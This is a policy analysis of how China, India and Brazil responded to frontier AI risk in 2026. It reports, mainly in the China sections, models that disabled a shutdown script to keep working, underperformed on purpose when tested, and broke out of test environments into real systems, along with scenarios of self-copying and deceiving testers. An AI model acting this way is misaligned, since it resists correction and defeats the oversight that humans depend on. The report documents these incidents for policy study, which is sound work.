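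Some scientists do have that kind of access. *AI Safety in China #26*, a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety group Concordia AI, lists the leaders of an expert group that first met in March 2026. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, chairs it, and his deputies come from bodies such as the computer emergency centre and a Ministry of Public Security research institute. At the first meeting, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance".

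However, the people outside advocates can reach may lack the authority to change policy. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog* describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries: the people who know how to test models often have no power to regulate them, and those who have that power cannot do the tests. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* gives more reason for doubt. It reports that Chinese academics argue intensely about AI governance, but that the government has grown cautious and much of what the academics say seems to have little effect on policy.

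Groups outside the state have no comparable access. A Chinese association normally needs official approval to register, and since 2017 foreign non-profit groups have had to find a Chinese sponsor and register with the police. In *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, Wang (2026) found that Beijing's proposals for the rest of the world also favor states, stressing cooperation between them and giving limited attention to anyone else.

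The nearest Chinese parallel to the July statement by American laboratory staff is 996.ICU, an online protest that programmers began in 2019 against working from nine to nine, six days a week. Several Chinese companies blocked its page in their web browsers. Two years later the Supreme People's Court declared such hours illegal, so the grievance did reach the state, but the programmers had no organisation that could press for enforcement. Frontier AI is a less familiar complaint than overtime, and a warning about it needs the backing of an expert whom the leadership already trusts, much as the American plan for seismic stations needed Velikhov.

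### What officials have written about loss of control

English translations of the official texts can mislead. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, so a phrase translated as "AI safety" may refer to censorship or hacking. TC260 has used "loss of control" both for AI that escapes its operators and for the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

At its plenum in July 2024, the Central Committee called for an oversight system for AI *anquan*. The clause appears with others on biosecurity and cybersecurity, in a passage on public safety that also covers food and medicines. The committee evidently saw AI as a danger to the public, but nothing in the clause suggests that it was thinking of models escaping human control.

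The idea appeared two months later in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024). The drafters could not rule out that a future AI might obtain outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. In 2025, China's national emergency plan put AI security incidents in the same category as earthquakes and epidemics, according to the essay *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*.

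At a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025, Xi spoke of risks that China had never faced before, and asked for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable". The government had used that phrase in its 2017 AI development plan, and Xi had repeated it at a Politburo session in 2018, so it was not a reply to recent warnings, as foreign readers sometimes assume. The emergency measures were newer. Xi wants to balance safety with speed. Southern Daily, the party newspaper of Guangdong province, quoted his wish that AI, like a fine horse, should run both fast and steadily.

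In its second framework, from September 2025, TC260 described a sudden "leap" in an AI system's intelligence, after which the system might gather resources and seek power. TC260 also adopted "preventing loss of control" as a principle and, as Sheehan and Singer noted, recommended "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote in an official explainer that the new version brought existential risks "into policy considerations".

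The timing and the earlier version's effects suggest that the framework was meant mainly for a domestic audience. TC260 released it during China's cybersecurity week rather than waiting for the United Nations General Assembly the following week, and the first version had already led to domestic standards. If Chinese diplomats had wanted only to reassure foreigners, they could have published a speech in English without involving the standards committee.

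Xi took up the phrase himself in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, when he told the World AI Conference that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". The translation appears in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by MIRI, an American campaign group that chose encouraging quotations to show that Beijing would cooperate. The collection is useful but leaves out the statements that point the other way. The date of the speech matters more than the choice of quotations. Xi spoke four days before OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, so the disclosure could not have prompted his remark.

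The third framework came out on 14 September 2026, according to the state news agency's notice, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) has the clearest official statement so far of the idea behind Anthropic's June warning. It says that AI is already showing a self-accelerating trend of recursive self-improvement, and that people should watch whether the speed and direction of its progress will escape human foresight and control.

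The drafters also added a box on models that behave in unintended ways. One model had altered or disabled a shutdown script to continue a task, and another had deliberately performed worse when it detected a test. Other models had broken out of a test environment and into real outside systems to improve their scores. They named no companies, but the last case fits OpenAI's July disclosure, and the first closely resembles experiments that Palisade Research, a Californian group concerned about loss of control, published in 2025.

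On the same day, the foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, sharply rebuked Amodei's essay, according to *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* (Lim, 2026). *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that the ministry dismissed the proposed slowdown as "fearmongering" and that state media called it a "Cold War playbook". One branch of the Chinese state was therefore warning of recursive self-improvement while another rebuked an American who had given the same warning. The two positions can be reconciled because Amodei had described AI development as a race between democratic and authoritarian states, and no Chinese diplomat could endorse an essay that put China on the wrong side. Lim attributes the rebuke to Beijing's desire for an equal say when governments set the standards.

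On 3 November China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, promised faster AI legislation and safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). The State Council had put a draft AI law on its legislative plan in 2023, but by 2025 the plan no longer named one. In August 2026 Sun Xiaobo, a foreign ministry official, told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up research on broader legislation, so work had resumed before the American company leaders made their appeals in September.

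### The Qiushi essay

*Qiushi* is the Central Committee's theory journal, and officials read it to learn which ideas the leadership approves of. Its 16 November 2026 issue included *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the real challenges of global AI governance"), under the byline Qing Yuan. One paragraph covers dangers that cross borders, starting with deepfakes, attacks on water and power networks, and autonomous weapons. Then, in the sentence that drew foreign attention, the author wrote that frontier models "already show signs of slipping free of human constraints". The author added that AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion", and that this could even threaten human survival.

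The translation is sound except for one phrase, *zhineng baofa*. It can mean an intelligence explosion, the English term for runaway self-improvement, but jacquesthibs (2026) noted in *Trump on superintelligence* that some Chinese readers take it as a looser "intelligence burst". The warnings about misaligned goals and human survival are the same under either reading. On 27 November, *Qiushi*'s website published a shortened version that left out the essay's proposals but kept the sentence on survival, so its editors had knowingly let the warning through.

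According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk that such an authoritative outlet has used. Sheehan's reading is more credible because he has followed the texts that led up to it. In 2024 the drafters could not rule out a future danger, and by November 2026 a party author was describing signs of it in existing models.

A sceptic could still point to the rest of the essay, in which Qing Yuan did not ask any developer to slow down and criticised "certain countries" for export controls and for forming exclusive clubs. The proposed remedies include technology for detecting risks, respect for each country's own way of regulating, and room for industry to experiment. International cooperation would begin with less contentious subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. These are sensible projects, but none would stop a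 model from copying itself out of a laboratory. Qing Yuan did call for safety red lines, but did not say where they should lie. An essay in *Qiushi* is also weaker evidence of policy than an order from the State Council, and jacquesthibs acknowledged that it might express only the journal's own view.

### What the law requires of developers

Under China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) before offering the public a service capable of influencing opinion. The company applies through the CAC's provincial office, which examines its documents and tests the model before sending the file to Beijing. The CAC can delay or refuse registration and suspend a service that breaks the rules.

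The tests show what the regulator looks for. TC260's 2024 standard for this review lists 31 risks, including political subversion, discrimination, theft of trade secrets and violations of privacy. A company must prepare at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. It also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse 95% of them. None of the 31 risks concerns a model that deceives its testers or escapes from its operators.

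The measures also exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China. OpenAI's break-in involved an unreleased model in an internal test, so the Chinese review would not have covered it at that stage. Hajdari also pointed out that the review does not cover changes people make to a model after its release. This is a serious gap for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards.

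Since September 2025 companies have also had to label AI-generated text, images, sound and video, both visibly and in the file's metadata. Regulators write other rules for one application at a time, which Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* calls a "small-incision" approach. It lists AI agents and companion services among the subjects of 2026. According to Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, a new Supreme People's Court rule requires someone harmed by generative AI software to show that the provider was at fault, though developers owe more care as their systems become more autonomous.

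The guidelines on agents, which the CAC and other bodies issued in May 2026, come closest to the advocates' concerns. They tell developers to improve their ability to detect, interrupt and reverse an agent's improper behaviour, and they list "operational loss of control" as a risk. But they do not specify how dangerous a model must be before its developer has to stop. The table compares China's rules and proposals with the four American demands.

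| American demand | Closest Chinese equivalent in late 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Mandatory security and content review before public launch | Tests for help with weapons, self-copying or escape |
| Outside auditors | Developers may commission third-party assessments | Any duty to do so, or evaluators working inside the company |
| Power to block | The CAC can refuse registration or suspend a service | Refusal because of catastrophic risk, and authority over models in internal use |
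| Capacity to pause | Circuit breakers for individual systems, recommended in the framework | Triggers and inspections for halting training |

China therefore has a regulator with legal power to keep a model off the market, which American advocates have failed to get in Washington. The regulator was given that power to control information. Adding a test for self-copying to its existing review would be administratively simple, far simpler than building an American licensing system from nothing, but it would happen only if China's leadership wanted the test.

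### Rhetoric without restraint

Beijing still seems to put AI development ahead of reducing risk. In the third version of its framework, TC260 called promoting innovation the "first priority" in the same paragraph that proposes research on shared norms for catastrophic risk. Writing about the second version, Sheehan and Singer also judged that Beijing gave development more weight than risk in both words and practice.

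Catastrophic risk also tends to get less attention as general principles become technical documents. A late-2025 emergency-response standard mentioned frontier risks only briefly, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. TC260's 2026 report on AI agents dealt mainly with data leaks, unauthorised tool use and cascading failures, although Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that it also included measures to limit an agent's autonomy. A state-linked institute built a safety benchmark with categories for power-seeking and hostility to humanity, but ChinAI observed that its May 2025 update gave results only for hallucination (models making things up).

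The essay *Local Detours on a Narrow Path* quotes a description of Chinese AI enforcement as "selective and uneven", with regulators acting in bursts when the party demands it. Companies are also openly pursuing recursive self-improvement, which the standards committee TC260 told them to watch. Jacquesthibs reported that Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea".

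The China Media Project, which studies Chinese official language, warned in *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) that Chinese and Western ideas of safe AI differ fundamentally. For a regulator whose main concern is political content, a model that refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square killings is safer than one that discusses them accurately. Foreign advocates who count every mention of *anquan* ("safety" or "security") as support will overestimate how much Beijing agrees with them.

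This objection is strong against the 2024 plenum and the content review. It is much weaker against the later frameworks, which describe AI systems copying themselves, deceiving testers and trying to avoid shutdown, because censors don't need these ideas. The sceptic's case is therefore strong on what companies must do but weaker on what officials believe. Officials may believe the warnings and still expect standards and better tests to manage the danger at a tolerable cost.

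### Where the language came from

The 2026 campaign came too late to have introduced the main ideas. TC260 had described loss of control in 2024 and made preventing it a principle in 2025. Xi's speech came six weeks after Anthropic's June proposal, but his phrase was already in use among Chinese regulators. Earlier Western warnings could have introduced the ideas, since the Future of Life Institute's call for a pause and the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction both appeared in 2023.

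The first framework also resembles Western writing in content. Its scenario of a machine that acquires resources, copies itself and seeks power follows an argument that the American computer scientist Stephen Omohundro set out in 2008 and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom later popularized. They argued that almost any goal gives a capable system a motive to gather resources and avoid being switched off. Chinese officials are unlikely to have compiled such a similar list by chance, although they could have reached the same conclusion independently.

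Outside arguments are most likely to reach Chinese policymakers through scientists who take part in both Chinese and foreign debates about AI. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed both 2023 American open letters, according to MIRI, and briefed the UN Security Council on extinction risk that July. In January 2026, 人民网 carried a dialogue with him about superintelligence from People's Daily, the party's main newspaper. He also helps to lead the China AI Safety and Development Association. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes the association as a pivotal development in China's governance of frontier AI. Another of the association's leaders, the computer scientist Andrew Yao, spent decades at American universities and warned in 2025 that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people".

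No public document shows that Zeng, Yao or anyone else in their circle wrote or proposed the sentences in the frameworks. Their influence is plausible because they had the ideas and the access, and the timing fits, but this is weaker evidence than the borrowed treaty text in the Soviet case. Zeng also runs his own research institute, and some of the thinkers he shares ideas with are British, Canadian or Swedish, so he and his circle were not simply passing on American views.

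The party's own interests explain why such ideas met so little resistance. It tolerates no rival centre of power, so it has reason to dislike a machine that nobody controls. Sheehan and Singer described the fear as one of AI escaping human, "and therefore the party's", control. This explanation fits the 2017 formula, which predates the American campaigns. It also fits the law, which is strictest where a model can influence the public and leaves internal research almost unregulated. It does not explain why TC260 worried about models that copy themselves. A wish for control also need not lead to a slowdown, because a government might decide to build the most powerful system itself and keep it under party supervision.

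American accidents explain the change of tone in the summer of 2026. On 24 July, three days after OpenAI's disclosure, a commentary on *Qiushi*'s website compared the models to an exam candidate who leaves the room to search the teacher's desk for the answers, and blamed lax American policy. In August, *当AI开始“越界”，国际社会如何扎紧安全藩篱* (曹, 2026), a long article in Guangming Daily, another party newspaper, covered incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The box in the third framework must have been written or revised within eight weeks of the disclosure. On 13 September, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced American models such as Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure.

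Chen called for stronger Chinese security, which shows that an accident can increase fear of AI without increasing support for restraint. Chinese officials can also no longer treat AI models' escapes as an American failing. In August, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, bypassed a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, the Straits Times reported.

The Chinese press used Western arguments to explain the accidents, so the accidents and the arguments worked together. The *Qiushi* commentator explained OpenAI's break-in with Bostrom's story of a machine that turns the planet into paper clips, and cited Hinton's estimate, given in Shanghai in 2025, of a 10% to 20% chance that AI escapes control entirely. The commentator also quoted Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who thinks such fears are exaggerated. The *Guangming Daily* article included a forecast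 by Jack Clark of Anthropic of a 60% chance that AI would create its successor without human help by the end of 2028. American warnings were clearly reaching the party's press, but these articles alone don't show that the warnings affected regulation.

Each cause seems to explain a different part of the record. The party's interest in control made the subject acceptable, scientists probably supplied the detailed scenarios, and the accidents turned a remote possibility into a current problem. Older American advocacy deserves some credit for those scenarios. The 2026 campaign deserves little credit for any policy change in Beijing, because the foreign ministry rejected its central request and no regulator adopted it. The Chinese and American governments agreed in September to hold further talks on AI, but neither promised to slow down.

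The standards the planning agency promised in November could provide more evidence about which of these causes is at work. If TC260 required every developer to test all its models, including unreleased ones, for self-copying and deception, the scientists' concerns would have entered binding policy, and censorship could not explain the rule. Standards that grade models mainly by their number of users and the sensitivity of their content would fit the party's older interest in controlling information.

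## Why did India turn towards an AI law in 2026?

In 2026 India's government promised a general AI law but said very little about loss of control, whereas Chinese officials had written about loss of control but left it out of binding law. The Indian government had told parliament in December 2025 that the country did not need such a law, but within six months the responsible minister said that it did. Most of the evidence suggests that the change was prompted by the hacking ability of one American model and by deepfakes and fraud within India. American alarm about AI grew over the same period, but there is less evidence that it influenced India's decision.

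### How the government changed its position

In July 2025 the IT ministry appointed a committee to draft a framework for governing AI and told it to draw on existing laws and review developments abroad, according to the government's Press Information Bureau. Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras, chaired the committee. The resulting AI Governance Guidelines, which came out on 5 November, contain seven principles, including "Innovation over Restraint", and no binding duties.

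On 19 December the government told the Rajya Sabha, parliament's upper house, that existing laws and sector regulators could deal with AI. It saw no need at that stage for a single law covering every sector. According to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026), the government named bias, discrimination, unfair results, exclusion and lack of transparency as the harms.

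The government did make binding rules on deepfakes, but under an old law. Since 20 February 2026, platforms such as X and Instagram have had to remove AI-generated content within three hours of a court or competent authority flagging it.

The first sign of a broader law came in late April, just after the government formed the AI Governance and Economic Group, in which several ministries coordinate AI policy. Aryan reported in *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (2026) that senior officials expected the group to push for a single legal framework for every company offering AI in India, including the developers of large language models. One official said that such companies "must be held accountable and comply with domestic laws".

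In June, Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for electronics and information technology, publicly made the case for a new law. He said that the world of AI was very different from that of 2000, the year of India's Information Technology Act (exchange4media, *AI era may need a new rulebook, says Vaishnaw*, 2026). S. Krishnan, the ministry's most senior civil servant, agreed on 3 July, saying that Indian law had been "adequate in addressing our initial concerns" but that "we may need to make a new law" (Kumar, *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*, 2026). Six days later he said that the ministry would start consulting interested groups and drafting (Nadkarni, *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, 2026).

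On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month. On 23 October he said that AI's risks had crossed a "threshold" that demanded legislation (Hindustan Times, *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law*, 2026), but promised the paper only in the "coming weeks". EconoTimes noted that he did not say what had prompted the change. By 6 December the ministry had published neither the paper nor any text of the promised law.

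### The techno-legal approach

Vaishnaw calls India's way of governing AI "techno-legal". In February 2026 he said that it combines legal safeguards with technical guardrails built into AI systems, according to Outlook Business' *We are measuring AI's positive and negative impact on society*. For deepfakes, a law might require platforms to label synthetic video, and software could identify it by reading a hidden watermark. Platforms would need the software to comply, and they would have little reason to install it without the law.

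He has often contrasted this with Europe. In Zee Business' *India to take techno-legal path on AI, prioritise innovation over regulation*, he said that many parts of the world believe "a law will ensure safety". He argued in *Ashwini Vaishnaw, Union Minister of Electronics and Information Technology*, and again on the day he promised the consultation paper, that a law alone could not contain AI's harms. The reversal of 2026 was therefore narrower than it looks. Vaishnaw no longer thought India's existing laws were sufficient, but he still expected to rely on technology for much of AI safety.

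India's AI Safety Institute follows the same idea. It is a virtual institute that works through several academic institutions to develop technical ways of preventing misuse, according to Northeast Herald's *India to add 20,000 GPUs soon, scale AI compute capacity*. The government supports thirteen research projects on responsible AI. Nadkarni lists their topics as bias, explainability, privacy, deepfake detection and risk assessment.

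A network of universities suits some of these tasks better than others. A university team can build a deepfake detector from public videos without help from any AI company. To test whether an unreleased model can hack a bank, the team would need the model, a lot of computing power and a secure place to run it. An American or Chinese developer would have to agree to share the model, or Indian law would have to make sharing it a condition of entering the Indian market.

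The approach also fits India's economic plans. Nandan Nilekani, a founder of the software company Infosys, has predicted that India will become the world's capital of AI use cases. Public spending follows that idea. The new governance group was to put most of its money into a few applications in health care, farming and education, with measurable results within 12 to 18 months. Ministries have submitted about 762 suggestions for using AI, and officials have selected twenty proposals for Indian language models. A white paper from the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser calls home-grown foundation models, the large general models on which developers build applications, "a strategic priority".

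When Vaishnaw promised rules on 8 October, he also announced plans to secure 10,000 more graphics processors, the chips that run AI models. A government with these plans will want a law that lets hospitals and start-ups adopt AI quickly. The government could still support limits on foreign frontier developers, but Indian officials have not asked for them.

### Timing

The table sets India's change of position beside events in the United States.

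| Date | India | United States |
|---|---|---|
| November and December 2025 | Guidelines without binding duties; government tells parliament that no general law is needed | — |
| February 2026 | Deepfake rules take effect | — |
| April | Governance group formed; officials expect one legal framework (29 April) | Anthropic restricts access to Mythos because of its hacking ability |
| June | Vaishnaw calls for a new law (10 June) | Anthropic calls for a way to pause (4 June); government blocks foreign access to two Anthropic models (12 June) |
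| July | Krishnan agrees (3 July) and announces drafting (9 July) | OpenAI discloses its models' break-in (21 July); laboratory staff publish their statement (28 July) |
| September | — | Laboratory leaders call for a slowdown |
| October | Vaishnaw promises a consultation paper (8 October) and speaks of a "threshold" (23 October) | — |

Most of the American campaign came too late to have caused the decision, as did OpenAI's break-in. Krishnan announced drafting nineteen days before the laboratory staff published their statement and two months before Amodei's essay. Of the 2026 campaign documents, only Anthropic's call of 4 June came before Vaishnaw's remarks. It preceded them by six days, but officials had been discussing a legal framework since April. The export order that cut India off from Anthropic's models came two days after his remarks, so it may have strengthened the case for a law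 but did not start it.

Mythos is the only major American event that fits, and it fits only loosely. The framework surfaced in late April, after Anthropic had restricted the model, but the November guidelines had already proposed a governance group, an expert committee and a safety institute, according to Prokerala's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). Mythos therefore cannot explain why the group exists, though it might explain why a group that began with voluntary guidelines was soon expected to want a law.

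The September appeals could still have affected what Vaishnaw said in October. His claim that the risks had crossed a threshold is stronger than anything he said in June. However, he had already favoured a law for four months, so the appeals at most made it seem more urgent.

### What the law is for

Vaishnaw described the planned consultation paper most fully on 8 October, at the Indian launch of a World Bank report on AI. He called safety the most important point, but specified "safety-related to AI use", according to The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026). He spoke longest about deepfakes, which he called a "nuisance", and also mentioned cybersecurity, harm to users, psychological disorders and training for workers. Most of these concern how people use AI products already on sale.

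He announced none of the four things American advocates want. He seemed to lean against independent auditing, saying that industry "has to take the primary responsibility" for the risks. Aryan (2026), in *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw*, also reported that companies would have a significant role in carrying out the rules. The consultation paper could still propose independent auditors to check on the companies.

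India came closer to controlling AI model releases in 2024 than it has since. In an advisory on 1 March that year, the IT ministry told platforms they needed the government's explicit permission to offer untested or unreliable AI models to Indian users. IAPP's *India's foray into regulating AI* explains that such advisories are not binding, and that this one continued an earlier advisory on deepfakes. Lokmat Times (2024) reported that Vaishnaw defended the advisory by saying developers should release a model "only after testing".

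That resembles the American demand for testing before release, but he had a different danger in mind. He spoke of the safety of citizens and of the democratic process, with a general election weeks away. The advisory also followed a row over Google's Gemini chatbot, which had told a user that some experts considered Prime Minister Narendra Modi's policies fascist. Start-ups objected, and the ministry dropped the permission requirement within two weeks. If the new law requires testing before release, the advisory could be one source for that rule, and what kind of test the law requires will matter more than the fact that it requires one.

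Vaishnaw's request to other countries looks more like American advocacy. On 23 October he urged the countries with the top three or four AI ecosystems to agree on principles for evaluating the technology, and said human oversight should extend across AI systems. Any international agreement on frontier AI needs shared evaluation. But he had made a similar request in July 2024, when he said only collective global efforts could meet AI's risks, according to The Federal's *Global efforts must to deal with AI risks, dangers*. Lokmat Times reported that in the same speech he said the global South wanted "at least some common basic principles" and gave misinformation in India's elections as his example of the danger.

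The request also has a diplomatic side. Vaishnaw often cites a Stanford ranking that puts India among the top three AI nations, which would make it one of the few countries writing the principles, alongside the United States and China.

One proposed use of the law does respond to frontier AI. Aryan (2026) reported in *Unified Command To Tackle AI Threats* that the government was considering a command centre for cyberattacks involving models such as Mythos. The planned AI law would give authority to the centre, which would coordinate central and state agencies and ensure that they installed new defences on time. Its members would come from government, universities and frontier AI companies. Officials wanted the centre because they expected that within months they would have drastically less time to respond to an attack.

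Fear of attacks on this scale is an AI safety concern, but the command centre would protect Indian networks from other countries' models without limiting the models themselves. American advocates who worry mainly about misuse could welcome the centre, but it would do nothing for those who want a pause.

### Indian campaigners and scientists

India has no prominent group that campaigns on catastrophic AI risk the way ControlAI does in London. Its best-known digital rights groups work on other subjects. The Internet Freedom Foundation (2025), a Delhi group, raised concerns about rights and procedure in its comments on the draft guidelines. It asked for an approach that was inclusive, transparent and grounded in the constitution, and complained that the ministry had initially given the public only 20 days to respond.

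International research on AI safety plausibly reached India's guidelines, most likely through Ravindran, a scientist who heads the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras. He chaired the committee behind the guidelines and also represented India on the advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence led by Bengio. The guidelines' list of risks includes malicious use, systemic risks and loss of control, all of which are also headings in Bengio's report.

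But in that text, India chose not to pass a new law. Ravindran's committee knew about the risk of losing control of AI in 2025 and still recommended relying on existing legislation and voluntary measures. His role may explain some of the vocabulary of Indian policy, but it cannot explain why the government reversed its position the following year.

Outside government, a few people have taken up the American argument directly. After the laboratory leaders' appeals in September, MK urged India in an article in The Pioneer to propose a verifiable pause. Vaishnaw did not mention the proposal in his October remarks, although he could easily have included a pause when he asked the leading AI countries to agree on principles.

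Anthropic had better access than any campaigner. On 6 June Business Standard's Hindi edition reported that Indian security agencies and IT companies would use Mythos to look for weaknesses in the country's digital infrastructure. After the American export order interrupted the plan, Krishnan confirmed that officials were negotiating with Anthropic and the US authorities, according to *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026). Meanwhile CERT-In, the national computer emergency team, used other models, with about 60% to 70% of Mythos's capabilities, to test software in a "war room".

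Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026) reported that CERT-In later obtained access to Mythos and began testing it on limited data in an isolated environment. Anthropic's representatives may also have argued for regulation in such talks, but no public record shows that they did. India visibly wanted the company's most dangerous product. Using such a model is a sensible way to find holes in one's own software, and it gives a government a reason to value frontier development as well as fear it.

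### Mythos or deepfakes

The speed of the official reaction to Mythos is some evidence that India is responding to global concern about AI safety. *Assess Mythos Threat By June 30* (Kawale and Panda, 2026) reports that in June the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, told banks to assess the threat from the model by the end of the month. The plan for a command centre followed within about a week. On 30 July Jitin Prasada, a junior IT minister, told the lower house of parliament that AI might increase "systemic cyber risks" by speeding up attacks. *India's Cybersecurity Measures Against AI Threats* (2026) adds that 1,470 people from 345 organisations had taken part in the government's cybersecurity exercises.

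Krishnan also made his remarks about a new law at a cybersecurity event, and an official directly connected the law with the command centre. By the standards of such cases, it is well documented that a frontier model influenced the officials responsible for defending Indian networks, and through them one purpose of a law they were drafting.

A longer list of harms supports the case for domestic causes. Nadkarni described how investigators found paid advertisements containing child sexual abuse material on Meta's platforms, and how the Bombay High Court ordered platforms to remove deepfakes of a government minister, Nitin Gadkari. IBM put the average cost of a data breach in India at a record 255 million rupees and classified 26% of malicious breaches there as AI-generated. When Krishnan spoke on 3 July, he was also dealing with Chinese apps that strangers had used to switch off electric rickshaws,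 and with an alleged theft of data from Tata Electronics, a supplier to Apple. Deccan Chronicle's *Centre Mulls Separate AI Regulation* (2026) presented his remarks as a response to online fraud and deepfakes.

Existing law also left gaps unrelated to frontier risk. Under the Information Technology Act, an "intermediary" such as a social network has some protection from liability for what its users post. When a member of parliament asked whether a chatbot company counts as one, Prasada replied that it depended on the service. The lack of a general answer gave the ministry a good reason to want a new law, even if models never improved again. Analysts were debating whether India needed new AI rules well before 2026 (Carnegie Endowment, 2024).

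Domestic problems do not easily explain the timing. Deepfakes, fraud and legal gaps all existed in December 2025, when the government said it could manage without a general law. Two months later, it tightened the rules on deepfakes. Voters were not demanding more regulation, since Indians were among the people least worried about AI in Pew's surveys. Harms at home may have been growing steadily worse, but Mythos was new, and it alarmed banks and security agencies, which have more influence in Delhi than digital rights groups.

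The global explanation does not fit the law's content well. If Mythos were the main reason for the law, Vaishnaw would presumably have said more in October about dangerous models and less about deepfakes and skills. The most likely explanation combines global and domestic causes. Mythos helped persuade officials that existing law was inadequate, and once they had decided to draft a new one, they used it to address the problems that Indian courts, members of parliament and police already faced. Ministries often do this because parliament's time is scarce and a second AI law might be years away.

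How much credit American advocacy deserves depends partly on whether Anthropic's conduct in April counts as advocacy. The company publicised Mythos's hacking ability and limited access to the model, when it could have released it quietly or kept it secret. Indian regulators learned of the danger as a result, so a public warning from an American company changed what Indian officials believed, which is learning in the sense used earlier. But the officials drew a different lesson from the one the advocates hoped for. They sought better defences, legal authority over AI companies and access to the model, and did not take up Anthropic's request in June for a joint way to pause. India would probably have promised much the same law after Mythos even if there had been no campaign for a slowdown.

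### The late consultation paper

Vaishnaw's one-month deadline for the consultation paper passed on 8 November. Four weeks later, the ministry attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026), which reported the explanation in the context of global concern about AI and encryption. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI had said in a joint statement that their models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. That news may have led officials to reconsider the paper, but it came too late to explain why they missed the original deadline.

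Ordinary slowness could explain the delay. A government committee on AI and copyright finished its first working paper in December 2025 and promised a second within two months. Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026) reported that the committee had still not prepared the second paper in October 2026. A ministry that is running late also has a strong incentive to blame a fast-moving technology. If the ministry's explanation is true, though, frontier AI first made Indian officials want a law and then made it harder to write.

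The delay gives American advocates more time to send the ministry evidence, or to help an Indian university or rights group do so, before officials settle on a draft. They would be wise to prepare the evidence in advance, because the ministry may again allow only a few weeks for comments.

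## Why has Brazil's AI bill stalled, and whose ideas does it carry?

Brazil's Senate passed Bill 2338/2023 on 10 December 2024, but the lower house, the Chamber of Deputies, has still not voted on it. The bill's main ideas come from the European Union and from Brazil's data protection and consumer laws. Its few articles on the most capable general-purpose models also follow a European example.

### How the Senate wrote it

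Brazilian legislators took up AI early. In August 2023 the Senate was examining at least four AI bills, according to RedeGN's *Marco regulatório da inteligência artificial no Brasil*. The oldest dated from 2019, and the Chamber of Deputies had already passed another, a short text of mostly general principles. The Senate wanted more detail, so in 2022 it asked a committee of jurists to write a new draft. They delivered it that December, about a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced it as his own bill in May 2023.

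American safety advocacy could not have been the source of the bill's basic structure, because the jurists had finished their work before the American open letters of 2023. American advocates could only have influenced what senators added later.

Senators had months to add to the bill. They first planned a committee vote for July 2024, but the committee's chair postponed it, and the rapporteur (the legislator who drafts the committee's version of a bill) presented a new text at the end of November, according to the left-wing news outlet Brasil de Fato (2024). The outlet also reported that the committee received almost 200 amendments and approved the bill after a deal among the parties, without recording individual votes. The full Senate then passed it unanimously, partly because senators had made a concession to opponents of social media regulation by taking the algorithms that recommend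 posts and videos off the list of high-risk systems.

### What it would require

The bill sorts AI systems by the harm they could do to people. Vilela, a columnist in Brasília, counted four levels of risk, but most of the legal duties depend on the top two, "excessive" and "high". The bill would ban systems with excessive risk, including weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, software that predicts whether someone will commit a crime, social scoring by the state, and systems that manipulate people into harming themselves. Police could use live facial recognition in public places only in cases the bill lists.

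High-risk systems include those that help decide who gets a job, a university place, a public benefit or medical treatment. Developers and users of these systems would have to assess the systems' effects on fundamental rights, keep records and provide for human supervision. Anyone affected by a high-risk system's decision could ask for an explanation, contest the decision and have a person review it.

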